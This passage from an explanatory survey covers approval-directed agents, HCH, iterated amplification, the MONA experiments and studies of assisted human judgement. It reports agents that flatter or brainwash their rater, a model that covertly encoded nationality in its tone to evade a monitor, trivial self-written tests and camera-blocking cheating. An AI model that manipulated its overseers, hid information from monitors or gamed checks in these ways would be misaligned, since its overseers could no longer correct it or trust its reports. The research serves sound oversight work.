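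The last main advantage is that developers can improve the overseer gradually. They can start with a simple agent and an ordinary person, use the agent to help that person judge better, and then let the assisted person oversee a stronger agent. HCH, the imagined person who can consult copies of themselves, is one possible overseer for a later stage. The current overseer has to approve each change, so they must be able to recognise a real improvement. An evaluator who gives an extra point for confidence might choose a confident adviser over an accurate one, and the adviser would then reinforce her error at the next stage.

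### Actions that mislead the overseer

An agent that maximises its rating might manipulate the person who gives it. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, draws on a discussion by Abram Demski to explain how approval-direction is supposed to prevent this. Brainwashing the rater, Hugh, is a good plan if the agent maximises the rating he gives afterwards. An approval-directed agent instead judges the plan by what Hugh as he is now thinks of it, so brainwashing gets a low rating and the agent rejects it.

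When discussing his original proposal, Christiano gave a numerical example in which flattery makes Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings, but he always rates honest work 0.1 higher than flattery. Before any flattery, he would give honest work 0.6 and flattery 0.5. Afterwards, he would give them 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that maximises the rating it receives will flatter him, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state, so honest work wins by 0.1 whether or not Hugh has been flattered. To learn this from examples, Arthur needs Hugh to rate some actions that it did not take.

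Manipulation that reverses Hugh's ranking is harder to rule out. Suppose Hugh would normally rate leaving him alone at 0.9 and manipulating him at 0.1, and a manipulated Hugh would swap the two. If Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters later, it has to predict whether it will have manipulated him by then. If it assigns this a probability of $p$, it expects ratings of $0.9 - 0.8p$ for leaving him alone and $0.1 + 0.8p$ for manipulating him. Arthur therefore leaves Hugh alone if $p$ is below one half, but manipulates him if $p$ is above one half, which makes its prediction come true. Christiano's main protections are to have Hugh rate each action as though it had not happened, and to let Arthur choose from so few actions at a time that a single one is unlikely to be enough for an attack.

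Even an unmanipulated Hugh has to look at a description of an action to rate it. One critic imagined giving a simulated copy of Hugh a description of every possible action and a dial to show his approval. The copy might turn the dial highest for a description that brainwashed him. Christiano accepts that training on human ratings creates this incentive. He writes that the actions will be "optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

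Christiano replies that Arthur searches over individual actions, so a manipulative plan succeeds only if each step wins approval separately. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, points out that this depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action. Christiano also replies that Hugh should be more capable than the process that generates the actions, which iterated amplification tries to ensure. But he concedes that even a weak process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

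He also notes that an action whose description confuses Hugh will not necessarily do harm when Arthur carries it out. This is much more reassuring about a meaningless string of symbols that happens to unsettle its reader than about a harmful plan supported by a persuasive but wrong argument.

### How long Hugh should think

Giving Hugh more time should help him see through a bad argument, but it could also change what he cares about. Christiano warns that a person who thinks for a very long time, or discovers that they are part of a thought experiment, might lose interest in the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation. Arthur would then follow the ratings of someone whose priorities the original Hugh does not share.

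Christiano proposes asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This is easier to predict and leaves less time for Hugh's values to drift. But it gives up some of the benefit of an imagined overseer who could think for as long as the problem required. Christiano hopes to recover it by strengthening the overseer in small steps, each with help from the previous generation of AI systems.

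If Hugh would rate an action differently after an hour of thought than after a year, the ratings alone can't determine which one Arthur should follow. Whoever sets the time limit has to decide which rating to trust. Christiano prefers the shorter period because he expects Hugh's values and beliefs to stay closer to what they are in real life. He makes this judgement about Hugh's reliability independently of the ratings.

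### Internal approval-direction

Arthur has to reason to predict Hugh, and that reasoning might itself be directed at a goal. For example, Arthur might choose calculations because they help it predict accurately. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether developers can avoid such internal goals.

His proposed solution, internal approval-direction, applies the same rule to the steps of Arthur's reasoning. Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. The rule cannot apply to every step, because predicting Hugh's opinion about moving a number between two parts of a computer's memory would require moving more numbers. For these low-level steps, Arthur just follows its program, as a goal-directed agent also must. Developers would choose a program and rules of thumb that tend to produce behaviour Hugh approves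 of.

Christiano thinks that an internally approval-directed agent could work better than one that maximises Hugh's approval. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly without understanding it. An agent that maximised his ratings might look for such actions, but an internally approval-directed agent would not, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Christiano writes that actions that lead to "reported approval but not real approval" do not lead to approval for approved reasons.

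This distinction implies that a high rating can be a mistake. If Hugh's rating defined success, an action he rated highly because he misunderstood it would still count as a success, and Arthur would have no error to exploit. "Real approval" presumably means what Hugh would think of the action if he understood it and Arthur's reasons for choosing it. That is close to the considered-judgement reading, so his actual rating is only evidence of the target.

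Critics of the proposal asked whether it only moves Hugh's errors from judging actions to judging steps of reasoning. The proposal should help when Arthur would have to search deliberately for an error in Hugh's judgment, because Hugh would presumably reject the step "find a wording that stops him from noticing the missing evidence". But he might well accept "remove unnecessary hedges" because it sounds like good editing. If he overrates confident answers without realising it, this step will produce answers that he overrates, even though he approved every stage of the reasoning.

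### Christiano's change of mind about black-box search

In 2014 Christiano doubted that developers could build approval-directed agents by black-box search, which means generating many candidates and keeping those that perform well, without looking inside them. "Black box" here refers to the agent rather than, as elsewhere, the overseer. He argued that data on approval would be scarce and that developers would have no control over the agent's internal reasoning. An agent that earned high ratings in tests might later behave differently, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximise it.

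By 2016 he had added a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought developers could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search, or with gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by repeated small adjustments. His priority was to make this work or to understand exactly what prevented it. He noted that the approach most resembles learning from examples, the version of his proposal he had been least comfortable with.

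This brought the idea much closer to how developers now build AI systems, but it left less room for internal approval-direction. Christiano later said that the internal version is not really relevant to advanced AI built with existing machine-learning methods. Protection against misleading actions then has to come mainly from a better overseer and from limits on what the agent can do in one step.

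Byrnes, who is sceptical of iterated amplification, sees two further obstacles. Nobody can inspect the billions of plans that an advanced AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute may be wrong. The person's knowledge also limits what the AI can do, because someone who has never heard of a technical concept cannot judge a plan that depends on it. Byrnes still finds the basic idea plausible because human pride seems to work in a similar way. For example, someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, because they imagine the friend would disapprove. Byrnes offers this as a case to study and does not claim to know how to build it into an AI.

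### Experiments with approval of single steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward over a whole task. Under MONA, training adjusts each action only for its own reward, which is

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn long plans whose steps make sense to the overseer, but training gives it no reason to prepare a trick in one step that pays off in another.

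In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

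In another experiment, a model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. Both methods used the same flawed reward, so the improvement came from restricting how the model could pursue it.

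The overseer's estimate must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten loan application by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the model again hid the applicant's nationality in the rewrite. They warn that a more powerful overseer could cause a similar problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling anyone that the method was improper.

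Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead a rater within one step. It also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would probably not have learned it. This is the limit Christiano described, and Farquhar and colleagues consider it worth accepting only when AI systems become too capable for people to detect their tricks.

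Most of these experiments used automated or ideal approval, so they provide little evidence about how well a learned imitation of an overseer would work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on a small scale, using a game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With perfect approval, the MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, it never cheated, but it usually failed to finish the task and behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little. A longer run would be needed to tell whether the learned approval was too poor to teach the task.

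## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

An approval-directed agent can only be as wise as its overseer, so Christiano used HCH to describe a wiser Hugh, one who can consult copies of himself. The idea grew out of a 2012 proposal in which one simulated person thinks for as long as they like.

### The 2012 proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable, instead of stating the values directly. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a precise version with two parts. H is a mathematical model of how one person would respond to any series of experiences. T is an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory. The simulated person, perhaps over centuries of subjective time, runs any programs they like on T and then returns a number. That number is the AI's utility, which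 the AI tries to maximize. The person can simulate the AI before choosing the number, so they can reward it for acting well.

An AI could form sensible beliefs about the result of this simulation without running it, just as people can be fairly sure that the simulated person would not reward torture. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the proposal to defining a number as the count of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to state but very hard to compute. Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

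In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's announcement of the proposal, one reader argued that a definition of H can be exact and still give an AI no usable information about H. Suppose the definition picks out H as the model that best explains a set of brain scans, and the scans are then replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can recover them in practice. An unlimited search could still find the scans that match the code, so the definition picks out the same H. But a real AI could not work out from the code that H would object to torture. The proposal's answer was that an AI could use what people know about one another, for example by asking them. The reader doubted that an AI in this position would know what to ask.

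Finding H is also difficult. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns against the obvious method, which is to take the simplest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, that program may just describe the whole universe, and the developer will have learned nothing about the person in particular.

Even a perfect model might lose touch with the real world. Another reader asked whether someone shut in a box for a hundred years would become mentally ill, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would soon create pleasant surroundings and some company. But he already worried, as he later did about Hugh, that the person would realise their situation was hypothetical. They could then come to care more about their simulated companions than about the real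 people the AI affects. If human values are largely selfish, as a third reader suggested they might be, the simulated people could eventually direct the AI to serve themselves instead of anyone outside.

Whoever builds the model also makes ethical decisions without meaning to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less charitable but also helps them understand suffering. Either including hunger or leaving it out could change what the person concludes after centuries of thought. The developer must also decide how long the simulation should run, and people have far weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong.

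*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply from 2012, objected that the proposal leaves all the real work of extrapolating values to simulated people. It recommended using neuroscience to find the procedure humans use to make decisions, then idealising that procedure by its own standards. This would avoid the problem of simulated people knowing they are hypothetical. But someone would still have to decide which parts of the procedure are values and which are errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone cannot settle that. Christiano proposed delegating the work because people facing a possible catastrophe may do better to concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

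### How HCH works

In a later essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gave the person a few days to think instead of centuries, plus an oracle that immediately returns their own considered judgement on any other question. He named a version of this idea HCH in January 2016.

Christiano defines it as follows. Hugh has a machine that answers questions. When he asks it something, it gives exactly the answer that Hugh himself would give to that question if he had the same machine. In symbols,

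$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = \mathrm{Hugh}(Q;\ \mathrm{HCH})$$

where the right-hand side is Hugh's answer to the question $Q$ when he can consult HCH. The definition uses Hugh purely as a black box and doesn't mention his values or biases.

Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't do it, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks the machine for each of them. A copy of Hugh receives the first, finds it too hard as well, and splits it again. A few levels down, a copy gets a question easy enough to answer directly. Each copy above it combines the answers it receives and passes the result back up. Time stops for each copy while it waits, so a consultation takes only the time needed to write the question and read the reply.

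This depends on Hugh's method. If every copy passes its question on unchanged, nobody does any work, and the definition no longer gives a unique answer. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. The writer cousin_it suggested a worse case, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano thought this was unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions without help and would not give such an answer to those. But he agreed that HCH has several solutions when a chain of questions can lead back to where it started, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. The simplest protection is for Hugh to ask only questions that are smaller, in some definite sense, than the one he was given.

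Estimates of what such a tree could achieve are guesses. cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, where each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could go roughly from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Anyone in the tree who needs calculus must therefore learn it within a day or rely on pieces that others have worked out.

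Christiano had considered a similar objection in his earlier essay. A four-year-old who could consult copies would still play terrible chess and have foolish opinions about political economy, because they wouldn't know what to ask. He thinks there is a good chance that adults have passed a threshold that the child has not. An adult can ask "How should I approach this question?" and use the reply. This is convincing for chess, since an adult can check every possible move in turn and would probably play perfectly. It is less clear for political economy, where the adult also has to recognise a good answer.

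### Strong HCH

In the original version, now called weak HCH, each copy receives one question, gives one answer and disappears. Strong HCH lets Hugh return to a copy and ask a follow-up question. Its messages can also contain pointers, labels that stand for a piece of data or for another copy.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that worked on dividing up difficult thinking, explains why pointers matter. Without them, the tree could not sort a list of a million items, because the first person would have to read the whole list before passing it on. With them, Hugh can send someone else a label for the list and open only the parts he needs. Pointers might also protect Hugh from a message that would confuse or manipulate him if he read it in full, because different copies could examine small parts of it and report on those.

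Researchers can also compare weak and strong HCH mathematically by replacing Hugh with a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input, and asking what a whole tree of such programs could compute. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that training aimed at weak HCH can reach answers to every problem that a computer could solve in exponential time. For strong HCH, this extends to every yes-or-no problem that some program could settle in finite time. These results assume perfect training and a Hugh who never makes mistakes. They make it unlikely that the tree's structure limits what HCH can do, but Hugh's abilities and habits still could.

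### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can build an unlimited tree of perfect copies, so Christiano defined three versions of HCH. One uses a real predictor $P$, one uses a real reinforcement-learning algorithm $A$, and one uses a real prediction market, in which people bet on what an answer will be.

| Version | What it produces | What it differs from |
|---|---|---|
| HCH$^P$ | $P$'s prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCH$^P$ | $P$'s prediction of HCH |
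| max-HCH$^A$ | The output $A$ finds when it tries to get the highest rating from Hugh, who can consult max-HCH$^A$ | The output $A$ finds when it tries to get the highest rating from HCH |
| HCH$^{\text{market}}$ | The market's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCH$^{\text{market}}$ | The market's prediction of HCH |

The entries in each row sound alike, but they can give different answers. Suppose $P$ has good grounds for predicting that a huge tree of perfect copies would eventually prove the conjecture. Its prediction of HCH should then be that the conjecture is true. But HCH$^P$ is a prediction of what Hugh says after consulting $P$'s own limited predictions. If those don't give him the smaller results he needs, he will say that he doesn't know, and $P$ will be right to predict that. Christiano expects HCH$^P$ to be generally less accurate than HCH.

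Its advantage is that developers can check it. They can sit a real Hugh down with $P$, record what he says and correct $P$ when it was wrong. Nobody can record what HCH would say, so developers could never correct a direct prediction of it or settle a bet on it. The second row has the same difficulty. Christiano thinks maximising a rating from HCH, which is essentially approval-direction with an imaginary overseer, is much more likely to lead to good actions than max-HCH$^A$. But ordinary training needs feedback on those ratings, and nobody can supply it.

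All three versions are therefore only proxies for HCH, which is a proposed stand-in for good judgement. None can be more capable than the predictor, algorithm or market inside it. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCH$^A$ can probably match its algorithm, but that the other two probably can't match their predictor or market. He also sees a conflict between ability and safety, because a cautious Hugh will reject some useful help along with harmful help.

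A small version of the problem with the 2012 proposal also arises here. In his earlier essay, Christiano considered training a predictor by asking a person random questions. Nearly all random strings are meaningless, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and still fail on every real question. And someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect something odd and might not answer normally. His solution was to choose training questions like the ones people actually ask while working on other questions. The person then sees only ordinary questions and has less reason to think that the situation is unreal.

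### Errors that copies share

As an illustration, take a small tree in which Hugh splits his question in two, and each copy does the same until the tree is three levels deep below him. It contains $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ copies, counting Hugh. Suppose that each makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that any mistake spoils the final answer. The tree is then right with probability

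$$0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$$

A tree ten levels deep has 2,047 copies, and on the same assumptions it would answer correctly about once in a billion attempts. Real trees may be less fragile, because a careful copy may notice that an answer from a lower level makes no sense. But Ought likewise warns that the chance of a failure somewhere rises with the number of people involved, so a larger tree needs more reliable members.

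If the mistakes are independent, voting helps a great deal. With three copies doing each of the 15 jobs and a majority vote deciding the answer, a job goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The whole tree is then right 99.6% of the time.

Now suppose that Hugh never makes random slips, but that 1% of jobs are of a kind he always gets wrong. Perhaps they involve choosing between a confident source and a hesitant one, and he always believes the confident one. With one copy per job, the tree is still right 86% of the time. Using three copies per job, or even a thousand, would not improve this, because every copy makes the same mistake.

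Every member of this tree is Hugh, so the tree keeps both the errors everyone makes and the errors peculiar to him. Voting may not even remove his random errors, since perfect copies who receive the same question in the same circumstances may all make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a related difficulty in judging whether an AI system is safe, because correlated pieces of evidence are harder to combine than independent ones.

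Extra copies can help if they do different work. One copy could ask what mistakes Hugh tends to make, and another could compare the track records of confident and hesitant sources and find that he trusts the wrong ones. Christiano hopes that this scrutiny will catch errors faster than it introduces them, and compares it to computing with unreliable parts. The scrutiny works only if Hugh would accept the correction when he saw it. If he would reject it however the question came up, HCH's answers will reflect the same misplaced trust.

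The tree can't make up for missing facts either, such as the date when the bridge opened or, in Christiano's example, the weight of Mars. Christiano doesn't see this as a serious drawback, because HCH can recommend an experiment when someone asks what to do. That works if Hugh knows he lacks the fact, but he won't recommend an experiment if he wrongly feels sure of the date.

### Is HCH like one person thinking for a long time?

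People often explain HCH as a substitute for a person who thinks for a very long time. In an online discussion of this comparison, one participant imagined choosing where to buy a house. Given enough time, a person could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare them on factors such as safety and price. Many copies of that person could instead divide the work, with some each investigating one feature of one neighbourhood and others combining the reports. A series of pairwise comparisons would then identify the best neighbourhood.

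This works because the choice of a house splits easily into parts. Another participant saw no reason to expect the same of problems in general, and asked where the comparison to a long-thinking person had come from. Its defenders gave up the strong form of the comparison. They said that safety needs only something like the claim that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, as when enough copies of a business owner draft a contract as well as someone who already knew how. The comparison was mainly a way of making that claim plausible.

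A person who thinks for years builds up skills and memories that they never write down. In HCH, a copy passes on only what it writes down, and copies in several branches may prove the same result thousands of times without knowing it. Ought points out that a tree can also fail without any copy making a visible mistake, because nobody sees the whole tree. It suggests letting copies inspect a record of the entire tree, but admits that understanding the record might require the ability they lack.

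The participants also objected to assuming that HCH would inherit a person's good intentions. One said that talk of a person thinking for a long time contains "a presumption of alignment" that can't be taken for granted for HCH, or even for a human who lived for 10,000 years. Such a person's values may drift over the centuries. Each copy in HCH thinks only briefly, so its values should stay close to Hugh's, but thousands of reasonable contributions may add up to advice that he would reject if he understood it.

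A critic of HCH argued that an altruistic Hugh with enormous resources might decide that curing a disease mattered more than answering the question he had received, and write about a cure instead. HCH would then reflect Hugh's values but be useless for answering questions. A defender replied that in practice "Hugh" would be a supervised group of people who could discuss difficult cases, and that each would make few important value judgements. This makes the behaviour less likely, but it relies on supervisors to notice when an answer departs from what the developers want.

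### Definition, computation or training target

Some of the disagreement arises because people use HCH for different purposes. One purpose is to define good judgement philosophically. Christiano called HCH the best precise specification he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, but added that it had plenty of problems. We can test such a definition by checking whether it fits clear cases. A Hugh who ignores the question is a counterexample, since an enlightened judgement about a question should at least address it. So is a Hugh whose copies all trust confident sources, unless we accept that whatever they conclude is correct.

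In the mathematical results, HCH is a model of computation in which a program replaces Hugh. The results describe which problems a tree could solve if its members did their jobs perfectly. A proof that the tree can solve every problem in some class doesn't establish whether Hugh would give wise advice about a war or a marriage.

HCH can also be a target for training. It is more concrete than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That proposal specifies the desired result, while HCH specifies a structure that developers can try to copy, though they must still argue that its results are good. Researchers have tried small versions, for instance by having people judge claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of an argument. Such experiments can show whether difficult questions can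 be broken into manageable pieces. They rest on the assumption that HCH is worth approximating, as does iterated amplification, the main training method with HCH as its ideal. Yudkowsky's objections to iterated amplification concern both the copies and how they work together.

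## Iterated amplification: training on the decisions of an assisted person

Nobody can build HCH, but developers can train a system to copy a person who has some help, then use that system as a better helper. Iterated amplification repeats these two steps many times. Christiano and colleagues proposed it for tasks too large for one person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person asked for a quick opinion may choose badly, and seeing how a real transit system turns out takes about ten years.

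### The algorithm

The method starts with a person, H, and an untrained question-answering system, X. The person working with several copies of X forms a larger system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. To answer a question $Q$, H puts a subquestion $Q_1$ to X, reads the answer $A_1$, asks another, and continues for a fixed number $k$ of subquestions. H then gives a final answer $A$. The full record is

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$$

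Producing enough of these records to train X would take far too much of H's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also train a human predictor, H′, to imitate how H chooses the next subquestion and combines the answers. H′ never has to solve a whole problem alone, so it should need much less data than X.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the program records each of H's decisions.
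2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to give the answers from step 3 directly, without any help.

X's answers are random at first, so they are useless to H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. The assisted person stays a little ahead of X, so X always has something better to imitate. H′ must also keep training, because the replies H receives change as X improves.

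The finished X answers without consulting anyone, and may use a completely different method from the splitting that produced its training data. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this version imitative amplification and explains that it would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. The safety of the result would depend heavily on which people take part and what rules they follow.

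### Where the goal comes from

Christiano and colleagues considered inferring people's preferences from their behaviour instead. That would require a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer if they didn't have their limitations. They write that such a model is not identifiable "because we never observe the ground truth about human ...".

Amplification therefore has no separate statement of the goal, and the only guide is how H splits questions and combines the answers. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by a similar loop, searching ahead to improve on its current play and then training on the improved moves, but the rules of the game determined who had won.

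In the transit example, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. X can help split these questions further, for instance by asking which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Suppose the answers show that one design is cheaper and the other serves a poor district better. H then has to decide how much extra cost the better service justifies. H′ learns to make the same decision, and X learns it together with the facts about costs and routes.

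H's mistakes enter in the same way. If H believes whichever subanswer sounds more certain, H′ will learn to do so too, and X will learn from the results. The records contain only H's decisions, so they don't show whether a decision reflects a value judgement or a bias. The habit is part of what X should learn on the definition reading, but on the evidence reading it is an error that each round of training can pass on to the next.

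The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, the group still provides a useful training signal. They also say that managing copies of X should be easier than managing employees, because the copies have no competing interests and can work one after another.

### Tests on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with definite answers. In one, X received a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after many shuffles. To find its position after 40 shuffles, H asks where it will be after 20, then asks where an item in that position will be after 20 more. The other tasks were:

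- working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the label that belongs to a connected group of points

The experiments compared amplification with supervised learning, in which the model X trained directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task. This supports the idea that learning how someone divides up a problem can take much less data than learning to solve it.

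A hand-coded algorithm played H in place of a human, and it always followed a suitable method for splitting the question. It also received guaranteed correct replies to the simplest questions, such as whether two points in a network were directly connected, and used them to reject some of X's mistakes. A person comparing transit designs has no such check on whether a design will serve a district well.

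The experiments therefore show that the loop can learn without access to the final answers when problems are split up soundly. They did not test the effects of human quirks, such as fatigue or a preference for confident answers, or whether people can split up realistic problems.

### Can people work in small pieces?

The organisation Ought investigated that question with human volunteers. Its *Factored Cognition* takes its title from Ought's term for breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, which might take 15 minutes each. Short tasks suit machine learning because developers can record far more examples of 15-minute tasks than of year-long ones.

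*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early experiment in which 103 programmers volunteered to work on mathematical programming problems in late 2018. One player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone, but in the relay each player had ten minutes before handing over their notes and code to someone new. The players started 40 problems and solved four, after a total of 48 hours of work. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably in part because nobody found an error in one line of code.

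One participant recalled needing the whole ten minutes to read what earlier players had tried. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But the experiment is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice, many problems received only a few turns, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. The relay also differs from amplification, which gives each helper a separate question instead of passing one growing set of notes from player to player.

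*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used a structure closer to a tree. An expert read a whole film review and made a claim about it that was meant to be clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step, based on their combined ratings.

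Ought analysed 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. With two layers of evidence, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. These figures depend on a rule for combining ratings that Ought chose after seeing the data. The judges disagreed so widely that two other rules gave 59% and 55%. A single layer of evidence gave 65%, so the experiment did not show that a second layer helped.

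Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, who were "kids" and "brats" in the quotations. Other details, such as one activist having finished college, showed that they were older, but these were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

Other mistakes were common to many judges. Under one combining rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that an important piece of evidence was missing.

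The ground truth in this experiment was also one person's judgement, that of the expert who had read the whole review. When Ought rechecked the claims, it found that three of the nine "false" claims were not necessarily false, and that five of the 12 true claims the method had rejected were ambiguous. Some of the method's apparent errors may therefore have been the expert's.

### Wentworth's criticism of problem factorisation

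In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people could have predicted these difficulties by looking at ordinary companies. He wrote the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant, but gave examples from experience. In one, a product designer who knows what an app should do but can't program works with an engineer who can program but doesn't know what the designer wants. A designer who can also program usually does much better than the two together. Businesses have strong financial reasons to solve this problem, yet they have found no general solution.

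Defenders replied that a tree of copies differs from a company because identical copies have no reason to compete for promotion. Developers could also work out an elaborate set of working rules once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted that shared rules might help and wanted researchers to test them on people. He was less persuaded that shared goals would help, because he had seen start-ups of about 20 people struggle to coordinate even when they mostly wanted the same thing.

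He also worried that in a very large tree, the messages that reach the top could be those that spread best. A copy near the bottom might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each copy above may pass it on whether or not it is true.

Both sides accept that some work divides well, as on a production line, but they disagree about how much of it must divide well for amplification to succeed. Amplification needs splitting to help only slightly at each stage, which is a low standard for any one question. But Wentworth thinks that aligning an AI system would involve a huge number of subproblems, and that a single one people can't split might spoil the result. Hubinger gives flashes of insight as a possible example of something a tree of people could not reproduce.

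### Recent experiments on assisted judgement

Researchers still propose splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests this for work that is hard to supervise, because attempts to improve people's direct judgement will probably not be enough. But some proposals no longer rely on people to split the tasks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes splitting by people as hard to extend to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong AI to break these tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge.

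In two large experiments in 2026, an AI system divided each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people and used GPT-5-mini as the assistant. On questions where the AI had low confidence, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than that of unaided people for fact-finding and 25 points higher for reading comprehension. It was no different on tests of detecting deception, and 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions. These are rough estimates because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources.

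The failure on deception came from how GPT-5-mini divided the task. People had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subquestions about the gardening advice and none about the suspicious behaviour, so the subanswers could all have been correct without helping anyone spot the deception.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by having the AI explain why each subquestion mattered. They tested 416 people on 3,957 questions, with a Gemini model as the assistant, and used the majority answer of three people for each question. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

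A likely explanation for these changes is that people were mostly reviewing the AI's work, although the comparison does not prove that assistance caused them. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subanswers. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking experiments by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

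Neither experiment trained a new system on the results, so neither tested the full loop. They most resemble a late stage of amplification, when Christiano and colleagues expect X to take over some of the splitting. H is then supposed to supply the judgement X lacks. If assistance makes H more likely to repeat X's mistakes, the next system will learn those mistakes as correct answers.

### Good workers and a harmful whole

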